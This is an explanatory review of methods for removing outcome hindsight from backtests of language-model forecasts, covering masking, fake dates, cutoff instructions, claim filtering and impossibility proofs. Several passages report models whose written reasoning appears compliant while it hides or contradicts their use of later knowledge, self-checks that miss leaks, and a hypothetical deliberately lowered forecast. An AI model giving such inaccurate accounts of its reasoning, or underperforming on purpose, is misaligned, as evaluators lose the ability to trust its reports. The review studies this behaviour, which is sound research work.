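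The choice of markets also depended on the outcomes. An automated probe was given each market's outcome and searched the archive for evidence supporting it, and Ye and colleagues kept only markets with strong evidence. After they also balanced the "yes" and "no" outcomes, 216 of 3,427 markets remained. This selection favours questions on which Reddit posts supported the correct answer, though it doesn't tell a model what that answer is. Searching the archive would probably help less on questions chosen without knowledge of the results.

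### Case files written after the diagnosis

Freezing a document doesn't keep out hints if its author already knew the outcome. Many tests of medical AI take their cases from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write after the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues measured how much easier this makes the diagnosis by having four language models choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for 1,053 emergency patients, using different versions of each case. The models were right 25.4% of the time with information recorded on arrival and the patient's earlier medical history, 39.7% with the kind of summary that benchmarks use, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary.

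Deleting diagnosis terms lowered accuracy on every version by 3–5 percentage points but left the gaps between versions unchanged. A filter for diagnosis names misses words such as "melena", which means black stool, a sign of bleeding in the gut. Replacing the names with a placeholder revealed more than leaving them in, at least for a simple text classifier, whose accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5% because the placeholder itself had become a clue.

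Hindsight does not explain the whole gap, because the arrival records lacked the patient's own account of the illness, which a doctor at the bedside would have heard. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. They also tested a possible leak that worries benchmark builders more. When an AI agent orders a test that the patient never had, a second model, often given the diagnosis, may invent the result. Giving five such simulators the diagnosis made their laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing.

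Six interactive agents scored higher with the benchmark summaries, but their ranking barely changed. The higher scores may therefore still be adequate for ranking agents, though they overstate how well an agent would have done at the time.

### Removing names

An authentic document from before the event can still reveal the outcome if the model recognizes whom it is about. The standard response is anonymization, which removes only the identifying details. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) introduced it for financial headlines that a GPT model used to predict share returns. Their program looked for the company's name, a shortened form of it, or one of its products, and replaced what it found. It made a replacement in 99% of the headlines from Thomson Reuters but only 78% of those in a second collection.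 They warned that hiding the name might not be enough, because other details can be just as revealing.

A language model can often identify a company in the news even when its name is masked, since a detail such as a drug approval or the number of stores can be enough. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) asked models to pick the masked company from four choices. Commercial models released in October 2026 were right 62–74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess made without reading the news.

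Dates need the same treatment as names, and an agent can encounter either in its tools' results. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for stock-trading agents, can hide the company, the date or both. Its software translates each alias into the real name before a tool runs and translates it back before the agent sees the result. The returns and other figures are real, so an unusual run of prices might still identify the stock.

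### What a date can trigger

*HindsightBench* measures how much of a model's hindsight comes from the date itself. The model sees US economic data for one month and proposes eight trading hypotheses, each with a direction. There are four versions of each prompt:

- **Date revealed:** the data, the true date and other context that helps identify the period.
- **Date only:** the data and the true date, without the other context.
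- **Date masked:** the data, with neither the date nor the other context.
- **Wrong date:** the true data, labelled with a date 66 months away.

For each version, the audit takes the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as September 2008, and subtracts the share in 36 calm months. Some gap is legitimate, because economic data look worse in a crisis. The effect of the date is how much the gap grows when the date is added:

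date effect = gap (date only) − gap (date masked)

The wrong-date version tests whether the pessimism depends on the data or the date label. The audit calculates the gap twice from the same answers, first sorting the months by their false dates and then by their true ones. The transplant effect is the first gap minus the second. If it is positive, the model's forecasts were more pessimistic when the label was a crisis date, even though the data came from another time.

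The table shows results for eight of the 15 models, with both effects in percentage points. The last column shows how often each model identified the year from the masked data, for months before its knowledge cutoff.

| Model | Generation | Date effect | Transplant effect | Year recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95% |
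| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 23.7 | 34.6 | 26% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 19.3 | 18.1 | 9% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 2025 | 41.6 | 30.9 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 6.3 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | −4.7 (not significant) | 0.8 (not significant) | 18% |

Both effects were significant in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three 2024 models with usable results. Size doesn't explain this difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B come from the same developer and use a similar number of parameters for each token, yet only the newer one reacted to the date.

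Newer models differ both in how developers trained them and in how recent their training text is, and the audit can't separate their effects. Among the twelve models whose knowledge cutoff it could measure, all those with a cutoff of May 2024 or later reacted to the date, and none of the others did. The cutoff fits the results slightly better than the model's year does, although twelve models is a small sample.

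GPT-5.5's masked answers may also draw on what it remembers, because it identified the year of every masked month before its cutoff. *HindsightBench* therefore treats its masked estimates as lower bounds. Recognizing the period is separate from being influenced by the date, since Qwen3.6-27B could rarely name the year but still changed its predictions when the date was stated.

In GPT-5.4-mini, the date widened the gap by 14.4 points and the other context by another 19.4. A researcher who compared only the revealed and masked versions would have found the full 33.8 points and might have attributed them all to the date. The estimates can also depend on technical settings. Running Qwen3.6-27B at a higher numerical precision reduced its date effect from 19.3 points to 5.6, which was not significant.

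### The same figures with a date in 2030

Another way to test for this is to replace the real date with one the model can't know anything about. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) used pairs of prompts with the same interest rate, growth and inflation figures. In one pair, they told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 apart from those figures, and asked it to forecast the US interest rate a year ahead. One prompt gave today's date as May 15, 2005, and the other as February 15, 2030. If the model followed the instruction and had no other reason to treat the two dates differently, its forecasts should be about the same.

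The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed on interest rates, inflation and growth. Changing the date made an especially clear difference around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008 with their real date, the models usually described the start of a recession. When the same figures were dated 2030, they emphasized inflation more and forecast higher values. DeepSeek's explanations often mentioned no real events and seemed sensible, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

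A model might also answer differently just because 2030 is an unusual date. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts across future dates up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed much less from one future date to another than between the real and fake dates, although in a few cases Qwen3's changed by about as much.

A more important limitation is that the instruction excluded the three years before the forecast date as well as everything after it. In the responses the researchers read, the models mostly referred to events from those three years, such as the financial stress before November 2008. A forecaster at the time would have known about these events, so mentioning them breaks the instruction but is not hindsight.

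In a second test, the instruction excluded only what came after the forecast date. All three models failed this too, but the real date, unlike the 2030 date, lets them legitimately use knowledge of the period. Clear hindsight was harder to find, but in a forecast dated August 2008, for example, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

### What masking takes away

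Like the 2030 date, masking has the drawback of removing what a forecaster would have known at the time along with what came later. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs. This is probably a bad sign at a struggling retailer, but may suggest careful cost control at a profitable technology company. With the name and number masked, the two announcements can look identical.

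To measure how much useful information masking removes, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read full and masked transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the risk that each company's credit rating would fall within a year. The calls took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, so there should have been no hindsight for masking to remove. The full transcripts still gave better predictions than the masked ones, and adding the masked estimates to the full-transcript estimates did not significantly improve the predictions.

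They describe the relationship as A = ρR + u, where R is the estimate from the full text and A is the estimate from the masked text, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is ρ, and u is the part of A that ρR doesn't account for, which varies from document to document. If ρ is 0.8 and the masked estimates contain no extra information about the outcome, they explain only 0.8², or 64%, as much of the variation in outcomes as the full-text estimates do. An evaluator could correct for a uniform weakening of the signal, but correcting for u requires the full-text estimate for each document, so masked estimates can be right on average and still not be a faithful baseline.

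Keeping some details doesn't easily solve this, because the most informative ones are also likely to identify the company. When Wu and colleagues masked everything except one type of detail, more of the signal survived if they kept numbers or the names of companies and people than if they kept places or other details. They estimate that nearly 60% of the signal lost to masking was lost because the model judged the same passage differently, and the rest because evidence had disappeared or the model had passed it over for something else.

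Masking replaces the original prompt x with a masked prompt x′, so it gives f(w, x′) instead of f(w, x). In the bill example, x′ might say only that a legislature will vote on a spending bill. Even if the model cannot identify the bill, its answer is a forecast for spending bills in general, whereas a forecast made on Monday would have used the country, the parties and the size of the majority.

This also makes a fall in accuracy after masking hard to interpret, since the mask could have hidden either the outcome or useful evidence. Wu and colleagues' comparison offers a way to tell which. On questions whose outcomes the model could not have learned, any loss of accuracy comes from hiding legitimate information. If accuracy falls much further on older questions of the same kind, the extra loss probably comes from removing hindsight.

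## Can a prompt make a model set aside an outcome it learned in training?

Simulated ignorance, unlike masking, leaves the question unchanged and adds an instruction, such as "answer using only what was known before Monday." This takes very little effort and can be tried on any model, and if it worked, almost every past event could be used in a backtest. In the bill example, the evaluator hopes that the model with weights w, given x and the instruction, will produce the answer that the model with weights w′ would have produced given x alone.

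Researchers have no control copy of the model that never learned the outcome. Instead, they look for later facts in what the model writes, or for forecasts that are more accurate than they should be.

### Telling a model that its memory ends earlier

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B that their memory ended on December 31 of some past year and that they had never learned anything after that. They tested the models on three sets of questions.

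| Set | Example | Answer wanted | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (675 questions) | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Semantic (303) | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual (689) | When are the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018? | 2020 | 19.2% |

The instruction counted as successful on the factual and counterfactual questions if it changed the model's answer, and on word meanings if the model's definition moved closer to the older one.

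The counterfactual score is probably low because the model has to do much more. A question about the president is directly about the fact that changed, and plenty of training text gives Biden as the answer for 2022. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021. To answer 2020, the model has to infer that something after 2018 caused the delay, disregard the delay, and work out the year from the usual four-year cycle.

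Forecasting questions often pose the same difficulty. A model asked about the bill might set aside the vote but still draw on later articles that described the majority as safe, because nothing in those articles marks them as the outcome. Gao and colleagues suggest that some training text also lacks dates, and that developers may not have trained models on instructions of this kind.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did much better on the counterfactual set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70–72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48–53%, compared with 12–20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The 19.2% is therefore not a limit on what prompts can do.

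But success here means matching an answer key that GPT-4o drafted and the researchers reviewed. The key is clear for the Olympics, but another question is about how somebody in 2021 would have predicted NVIDIA's share price in 2023. Its key, "gradual growth", is a reasonable guess at that prediction but doesn't come from a forecast recorded in 2021.

### Making the model restate its cutoff

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the counterfactual results with two prompts that have the model write a sentence before it answers. In Self-Recall, the sentence states the model's cutoff, and in Question-Recall, it gives relevant facts with their years. Using both, in that order, raised the share of correct counterfactual answers from 39.0% to 58.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 50.5% to 66.4% for GPT-4o, and from 61.6% to 70.2% for gpt-oss-120b.

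Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead cut GPT-4o's score to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that free reasoning brings up later facts, which then shape the answer. The same request made almost no difference to the score of gpt-oss-120b, which is already a reasoning model.

These scores also depend heavily on the question set. With the same basic instruction, and counting any changed answer as a success, GPT-4o scored 56.7% in Asai and colleagues' test and 14.4% in Gao and colleagues' test. Asai and colleagues dropped questions that at least one of their models got wrong without the instruction, which may explain part of the difference.

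They also built a test from 900 historical events, asking whether each had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The combined prompt raised Llama's average success from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the correct answer was "no" at all ten cutoffs, so a prompt that only made the model more likely to say "no" would also have raised the score.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model has set the outcome aside. One question was whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. A step-by-step response included the June 2021 date of the legislature's vote to adopt it, followed by a statement that the model had no information about events after 2020. The final answer was "No", which matches the answer key. Asai and colleagues caution that their prompts can't guarantee true forgetting.

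### Forecasts under simulated ignorance

A forecast is a probability, so knowing the outcome can affect it without making it plainly right or wrong. Li and colleagues tested this with 9 models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, a date before any of the questions resolved.

They compared two groups of questions. The 201 early ones had resolved before the earliest knowledge cutoff of any of the nine models (April 2024), so every model could have learned the answers. The 276 late ones resolved after the latest cutoff (January 2025), so no model could have. Each model answered each question three times under each prompt, and the researchers averaged the answers. They defined the gap as

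gap = mean Brier score on late questions − mean Brier score on early questions

If the instruction made models ignorant of the outcomes, the early questions should be about as hard for them as the late ones, and the gap should be near zero. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

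With the instruction, the gap was 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. When the prompt also asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet the written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction, since an automated check found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the others'. Human reviewers agreed with the check on 94% of a sample of 36, so it probably found most explicit references.

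Li and colleagues think training for both correct answers and good-looking reasoning teaches models to justify an answer they have already learned. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and reasoning models may simply have memorized more. The result also doesn't contradict the success of reasoning models on counterfactual questions, because a model can work out that the Olympics were due in 2020 and still give a probability for an election that seems to reflect knowledge of the outcome.

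### Could something other than leakage explain the gap?

The late questions might have been harder. To check this, Li and colleagues scored the forecasts that people on Metaculus made in the first two weeks after each question opened. The human Brier scores were 0.232 on the early questions and 0.243 on the late ones, a difference of only 0.011. The paper compares this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, from 0.11 to 0.24, and attributes those scores to the instructed condition. But 0.13 is about twice the gaps it reports elsewhere with the instruction, so it is probably the gap without the instruction. In that case, the gap left to explain with the instruction is about 0.07, still more than six times the human difference.

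The human forecasts also don't account for how much further ahead the model had to predict on the late questions. The early questions resolved within about 15 months after January 2023, and the late ones at least two years after it. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably have done worse on the late questions. The people on Metaculus didn't face this problem, because they had current news whenever a question opened. Some of the remaining gap could therefore appear even if the instruction worked.

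On the late-2024 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. This comparison avoids both problems because the two models answered the same questions. But DeepSeek's training data covered about three more months of news, which could explain some of its lead even if it hadn't learned the outcomes. Someone who followed a negotiation through November could forecast its December result better than someone who stopped reading in September.

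Li and colleagues argue that recency can't explain the difference because the distance to the questions was the same for both models, one to three months. That distance is right for GPT-5.1, whose training text stopped before the questions resolved, but DeepSeek's training text continued through the whole period. The two models' similar scores on 2025 questions don't rule out recency either, because news from late 2024 would help less with more distant events. Li and colleagues also don't report how many late-2024 questions they used.

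Tracking each model's score over time provides a further check. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 around September 2024 and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 around January 2025, each close to that model's cutoff. This is good evidence against a general change in question difficulty. It also favours leakage over recency, because the value of recent news should fade gradually, while knowledge of outcomes stops more suddenly. But quarterly scores are too coarse to distinguish a sudden change from one spread over a few months. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) also proves that such before-and-after gaps cannot isolate leakage without further information.

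These objections weaken the claim that leaked outcomes account for 52% of the gap more than they weaken the claim that the instruction failed. A model that followed the instruction would have ignored the news from late 2024 as well as the outcomes, so DeepSeek's advantage is evidence that the instruction failed, whichever of the two it came from. Eliseev and Seleznev's fake dates support the same conclusion without comparing different questions, since their models' forecasts changed when only the stated date was changed.

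Some individual answers also clearly violate the prompt's instruction. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%. In its reasoning, it cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications, which came after the date it was supposed to be answering from.

### Counting visible leaks

Other studies check whether the answer itself contains later information. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on four tasks with a stated cutoff: predicting share prices, dating unexpected events, listing facts about a topic, and naming notable research papers. For share prices and events, the researchers first asked without a cutoff and kept only the cases where the model knew the answer, so that it would not get credit for hiding something it never knew.

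The effect of explicitly telling a model not to use later information depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o's leakage on share prices fell from 86.6% to 7.2%. But when the models were asked to name papers published before a certain day, the share of lists that included at least one later paper rose from 82.0% to 86.1% for GPT-4o and from 66.2% to 80.5% for Claude.

Asking a model to check its own answer often helped, but the check could miss leakage. When given a cutoff of July 2018, GPT-4o listed the paper that introduced the language model BERT, published three months later, and its check found no leakage.

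Leaks were more common when the cutoff was close to the event. With the explicit instruction, GPT-4o gave the exact date of an unexpected event 38.0% of the time when the cutoff was a week earlier, and 3.5% when it was a year earlier. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. GPT-5.4 leaked 49.6% of the time with a cutoff one day before the event and 7.2% with a cutoff thirty days before. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked 48.0% and 5.2% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 40% at both distances. This is a problem for backtests, which often need a forecast from shortly before the outcome.

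### Wording, position and training

Ding and colleagues also varied how the prompt stated the cutoff. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced fewer leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". They take this as a sign that models respond to the wording and have no stable sense of the cutoff. But the second instruction doesn't forbid using later knowledge, so the two aren't quite equivalent. The same sentence also worked better before the question than after it, which is harder to attribute to a difference in meaning.

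Ding and colleagues' remedy, temporal critique fine-tuning, goes beyond prompting because it changes the model's weights. The teacher model, GPT-5.4, receives a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, explains whether the answer uses information from after the cutoff, and gives a verdict of right or wrong. They then train a smaller model, Qwen2.5, to produce the same explanations and verdicts. After training, the smaller model answers questions directly, without writing a critique first.

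This reduced average leakage by 41.89 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and by 37.79 in the 14-billion version. These figures average two very different results:

| Model and task | Leakage before | Leakage after | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, dating events | 76.75% | 0.75% | 76.00 |
| 7B, listing facts | 21.82% | 14.04% | 7.78 |
| 14B, dating events | 69.80% | 5.80% | 64.00 |
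| 14B, listing facts | 23.34% | 11.76% | 11.58 |

Most of the improvement comes from questions that ask when an event happened. Every cutoff in this task falls before the event, so the right response is always "I don't know". For example, one question asks for the date of the 2018 rescue of twelve boys from a Thai cave, with a cutoff a month before the rescue. A model that had learned to refuse every question of this type would have a leakage rate of zero, and the test wouldn't show whether it also refused when the cutoff allowed it to know the date.

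The gains in listing facts are smaller but more informative. In the smaller model, the share of claims supported by information from before the cutoff rose from 61.7% to 66.2%, so that model wasn't just avoiding the task. But neither task requires a probability, which a forecaster has to give. Even if the trained model forecast well, its weights would differ from the original model's, and the training might have changed more than its use of later facts.

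### Filtering the reasoning claim by claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, leave the weights alone and check the reasoning before the final forecast. Their system, TimeSPEC, works as follows:

1. A model searches for pages dated before the cutoff and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A supervisor splits the reasons into single claims and checks when each became publicly knowable.
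3. If any claim is too late, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check.
4. A final step makes the forecast from only the question and the claims that passed.

To measure leakage, they weight each claim by how much it changes the prediction. This weight, the claim's Shapley value φᵢ, is the average change from adding the claim, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. With ℓᵢ equal to 1 for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise,

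leakage rate = Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

Suppose a forecast for the bill rests on three claims with weights of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and only the first is leaked. Then the leakage rate is 0.20/0.30, or 67%, although only one claim in three is leaked.

On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, TimeSPEC had a lower leakage rate than a simple date instruction. The rate was 1.8% against 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B and 1.0% against 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5. The difference was small for Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.8% against 1.0%. TimeSPEC cut the rate by 83–89% compared with date-filtered search without a supervisor.

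Zhang and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-35B on three tasks that differ in how much later knowledge should help. The table gives its score on each task, where 1 is perfect, followed by the leakage rate.

| Task | Date instruction only | Filtered search only | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares over the start of the pandemic | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Predicting basketball salaries | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
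| Predicting US Supreme Court rulings | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

The share task set the date to December 1, 2019, before the public knew about Covid-19, and asked the model to rank companies by their returns over the next six months. The score fell, as one would expect if the filter removed knowledge of the pandemic. Zhang and colleagues also describe the lower score as what an honest analyst could have produced at the time, but they have no forecasts from December 2019 to support this. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, so the filtered score of 0.613 could reflect real skill, surviving knowledge of the pandemic, or both.

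TimeSPEC's final step keeps rejected claims out of the prompt, but the model that reads the remaining claims still has the outcome in its weights. It could draw on that knowledge to give the right probability and cite the approved claims as its reasons. It could also have chosen those claims because they pointed to the known result, like the facts selected in hindsight in Ling's study of medical diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked knowledge but doesn't remove it.

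### Why a clean answer may still be the wrong one

In the bill example, the training counterfactual was 70%. Told to answer as of Monday, the present model could give 96% and cite the government's majority, which was public knowledge at the time. It could also decline to answer, or give 44% to avoid seeming too well informed. None of these responses would visibly leak the outcome, so all three would pass an audit of the model's reasoning, but none is the pre-outcome prediction.

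It is difficult to prove from a single forecast that a model used hidden knowledge of the outcome. In Li and colleagues' study, a Gemini model put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 4%. The model noted that quick ceasefires are rare and gave 10–20% as a rough starting point. The lower final figure could reflect knowledge that the war continued, or an ordinary judgement about that particular war.

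Refusals can make a method look better or worse than it is, depending on how the test counts them. On the event-dating task, they count as success. In one share-price case in *ExAnte*, a model had predicted $256.06 for Microsoft, close to the actual $258.09. When asked whether it had used later information, the model replied that it could not predict future prices and would keep its previous answer, which left the leaked figure in place.

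Overcorrection can be just as hard to identify. When the instruction cut GPT-4o's share-price leakage to 7.2%, the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491. The model may have given wild answers to avoid the true ones, but stock splits could also explain part of the rise. Amazon and Alphabet each split their shares 20-for-1 in mid-2022, so a forecast based only on what was known in 2021 could have been about twenty times the later quoted price. If the analysts' figures were adjusted for the splits, some of the apparent overcorrection may have been the model ignoring later knowledge, as instructed.

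The definition of a leak on this task adds to the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues count any prediction within 3% of the actual price as leaked, which includes lucky forecasts and misses remembered prices that the model shifts by 5%. With no instruction, widening the limit to 10% raised Gemini's leakage rate from 42% to 65%.

Forecast scores can be compared without judging what a model has written, but opposite errors can still cancel in the average. Overcorrection on some early questions could offset leakage on others and bring Li and colleagues' gap to zero. A small gap therefore wouldn't show that any particular forecast was right, though a large one is evidence that the instruction may have failed.

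A useful control would be to give the same instruction on questions that resolved after the model's training, with the cutoff set to the end of its training text. The model would not know these outcomes, so any change in its forecasts would be a side effect of the wording. Only a comparison with forecasts the model made before it learned an outcome could show whether the instruction can suppress that knowledge.

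Some benchmark builders no longer rely on instructions. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on biomedical research, uses only papers that appeared after June 2026, the latest stated cutoff among its models, on the grounds that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date does not work. It bases this claim on earlier studies and did not test such instructions on its own models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Those models may follow a date instruction better than their predecessors, but none of the experiments above tested them.

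## Do questions resolved after the training cutoff give a clean baseline?

BioStudyBench tests models only on material from after their training cutoff, and this approach also works for forecasts. A model with frozen weights and no search tool cannot have seen an outcome that occurred after its training text ended. In a knowledge-cutoff split, researchers score a model separately on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff, and treat the score on the later questions as its forecasting skill without hindsight.

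A model's scores before and after its training cutoff can be very different. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o, which has an October 2023 cutoff, for the US unemployment rate in each month since 1990. Its average error was 0.03 percentage points for months before the cutoff and 0.26 for months after. The accuracy before the cutoff almost certainly comes from memory.

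For a question that resolves after the cutoff, the prompt and training counterfactuals are the same, so running the model gives the pre-outcome prediction directly. The prompt, including any standing instructions the provider adds, still must not reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues mention that the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

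However, these predictions are for other questions. In the bill example, the vote took place in May and the model's training text runs to August. Suppose an evaluator tests the model on 200 legislative votes from September onward and its mean Brier score is 0.18. That is good evidence of how well the model forecasts votes in general, but it doesn't show whether the model would have given this bill a 70% or a 40% chance of passing.

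The later score is also an unreliable test of whether leakage inflated the earlier one, though many evaluators use it that way. They infer that leakage inflated the earlier score if the model does much better before its cutoff than after it, and that it did not if the two scores are similar.

### Skill, recency and leakage

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie treat a backtest score as a mixture of skill, recency and leakage. The evaluator wants to measure skill. Recency and leakage are hard to tell apart because both depend on the cutoff. A model has fresh background knowledge about a question that resolved just before its cutoff, but its training text may also report the answer. It has neither advantage on a question that resolved long after the cutoff.

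Let g be the time from the cutoff to the day a question resolved, so that g is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. Let m(g) be the model's average Brier score on such questions, and h(g) the score it would have had using only legitimate information. If L(g) is the improvement due to leakage, then

m(g) = h(g) − L(g), where L(g) ≥ 0 before the cutoff and L(g) = 0 after it.

Skill sets the general level of h, and recency is one reason h changes with g. The full version also allows for each question's difficulty. The evaluator wants to know the inflation B, which is the average of h(g) − m(g) over the questions that resolved before the cutoff.

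Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts, outcomes and dates do not determine B. After the cutoff, L is zero, so the evaluator observes h directly. Before the cutoff, the evaluator observes only the difference between h and L, and a worse honest score combined with more leakage gives the same difference. To see this, choose any number t between 0 and 1 and set

h(g) = m(g) + t(1 − m(g)) and L(g) = t(1 − m(g)).

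Subtracting the second from the first gives m(g) for any value of t. As t goes from 0 to 1, B goes from zero to one minus the average pre-cutoff score, and every value in that range fits the data equally well.

Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.21 after it. If the model would have scored 0.21 in both periods without leakage, leakage accounts for the whole difference of 0.06. If the model's fresher knowledge of the earlier period explains the difference, leakage accounts for none of it. If the earlier questions were harder and the model would have scored 0.24 on them without leakage, then leakage lowered its score by 0.09. The formal upper limit on the effect is 0.85, which would require every forecast made without leakage to be completely certain and wrong.

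More questions from before the cutoff would not help the evaluator estimate B, because they only make the estimate of m more precise. With 100 questions, the evaluator may be unsure whether m is 0.15 or 0.17. With a million, the evaluator would know which, but B could still be anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions from after the cutoff would make the estimate of h more precise for that period, but h may have been different earlier. The evaluator could narrow the range for B to between 0 and 0.10 by assuming that the honest forecasts would have done no worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. But that assumption doesn't come from the scores, and more questions would not narrow the new range either.

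Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage, since the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have raised the scores on them. Zhang and Stadie also cite a study in which scores on questions written or reworded by a language model didn't drop after the cutoff, even though the tested models had been exposed to the underlying material.

The theorem is strong partly because it assumes little about the honest score, which can change in any way over time, including a sudden jump exactly at the cutoff. An evaluator may still be able to estimate the leakage if legitimate knowledge fades gradually, or if a model known to be clean is available for comparison.

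### Four models that looked contaminated

Zhang and Stadie also demonstrate the problem on real models. They took 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that continually adds new forecasting questions, and put them to GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3. For each model, they kept only the questions that had resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. They scored each forecast p by how much it improved on the human crowd's forecast c:

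s = (c − y)² − (p − y)².

They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared the two halves. All the questions resolved after the model's training cutoff, so leakage should not have affected either half. But four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The gap for the fifth, MiniMax-M3, was 0.017 and not significant. An auditor who wrongly placed the cutoffs at these median dates would have concluded that four of the models were contaminated.

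MiniMax-M3 has the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. When the researchers restricted every model to that same period, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant. They conclude that the size of the gap depends on the length of the period, as one would expect from recency. The shorter period also makes the estimates less certain, and a gap of 0.05 for Kimi K2.6 would still be consistent with the data. Changes in the crowd's accuracy could also have contributed to the gaps, because the score measures each model against the crowd, but such changes could also make a clean model fail the check.

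A more serious doubt is whether the stated cutoffs are right. The researchers argue that if a model had trained on text from well after its stated cutoff, it would still have shown a gap in the common period, when the other models' gaps disappeared. This only follows if the later text ran past the beginning of March 2026. GPT-5.5 has a stated cutoff of December 1, 2025. If its training text ran to the end of February, the outcomes of questions from January and February could have leaked. That would produce a gap in the full test and none from March onward, which is what the researchers found. Repeating the test with questions that resolved after each model's release would remove this doubt.

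### What the model's own answers can't reveal

Lopez-Lira and colleagues published an earlier impossibility result about a single answer instead of an average score. In the notation used here, the evaluator wants f(w′, x) but can only see how the model with weights w answers, perhaps when told to "use only data before 2010".

The proof describes two possible worlds. In both, the present model follows the instruction as best it can and answers that the bill will pass. A model trained without the later text would have given the same answer in the first world, but in the second it would have said that the bill would fail. The evaluator never sees that other model, so they cannot tell the two worlds apart. The argument also applies to probabilities. If the present model gives 96%, the model trained without the later text could have given 70%, 5% or any other figure.

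Checking a model's answer against the outcome doesn't show whether the model predicted it or remembered it. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a forecasting error or an imitation of what people believed at the time. In one test, researchers told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter had exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, although that period included only five complete quarters.

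The proof assumes nothing about how w and w′ are related, even though the two models would share a design and most of their training text. Any information about that relationship, such as a forecast from a similar model with an earlier cutoff, would be evidence about the missing answer. The result therefore shows only that the present model's answers are not enough by themselves to estimate the pre-outcome prediction.

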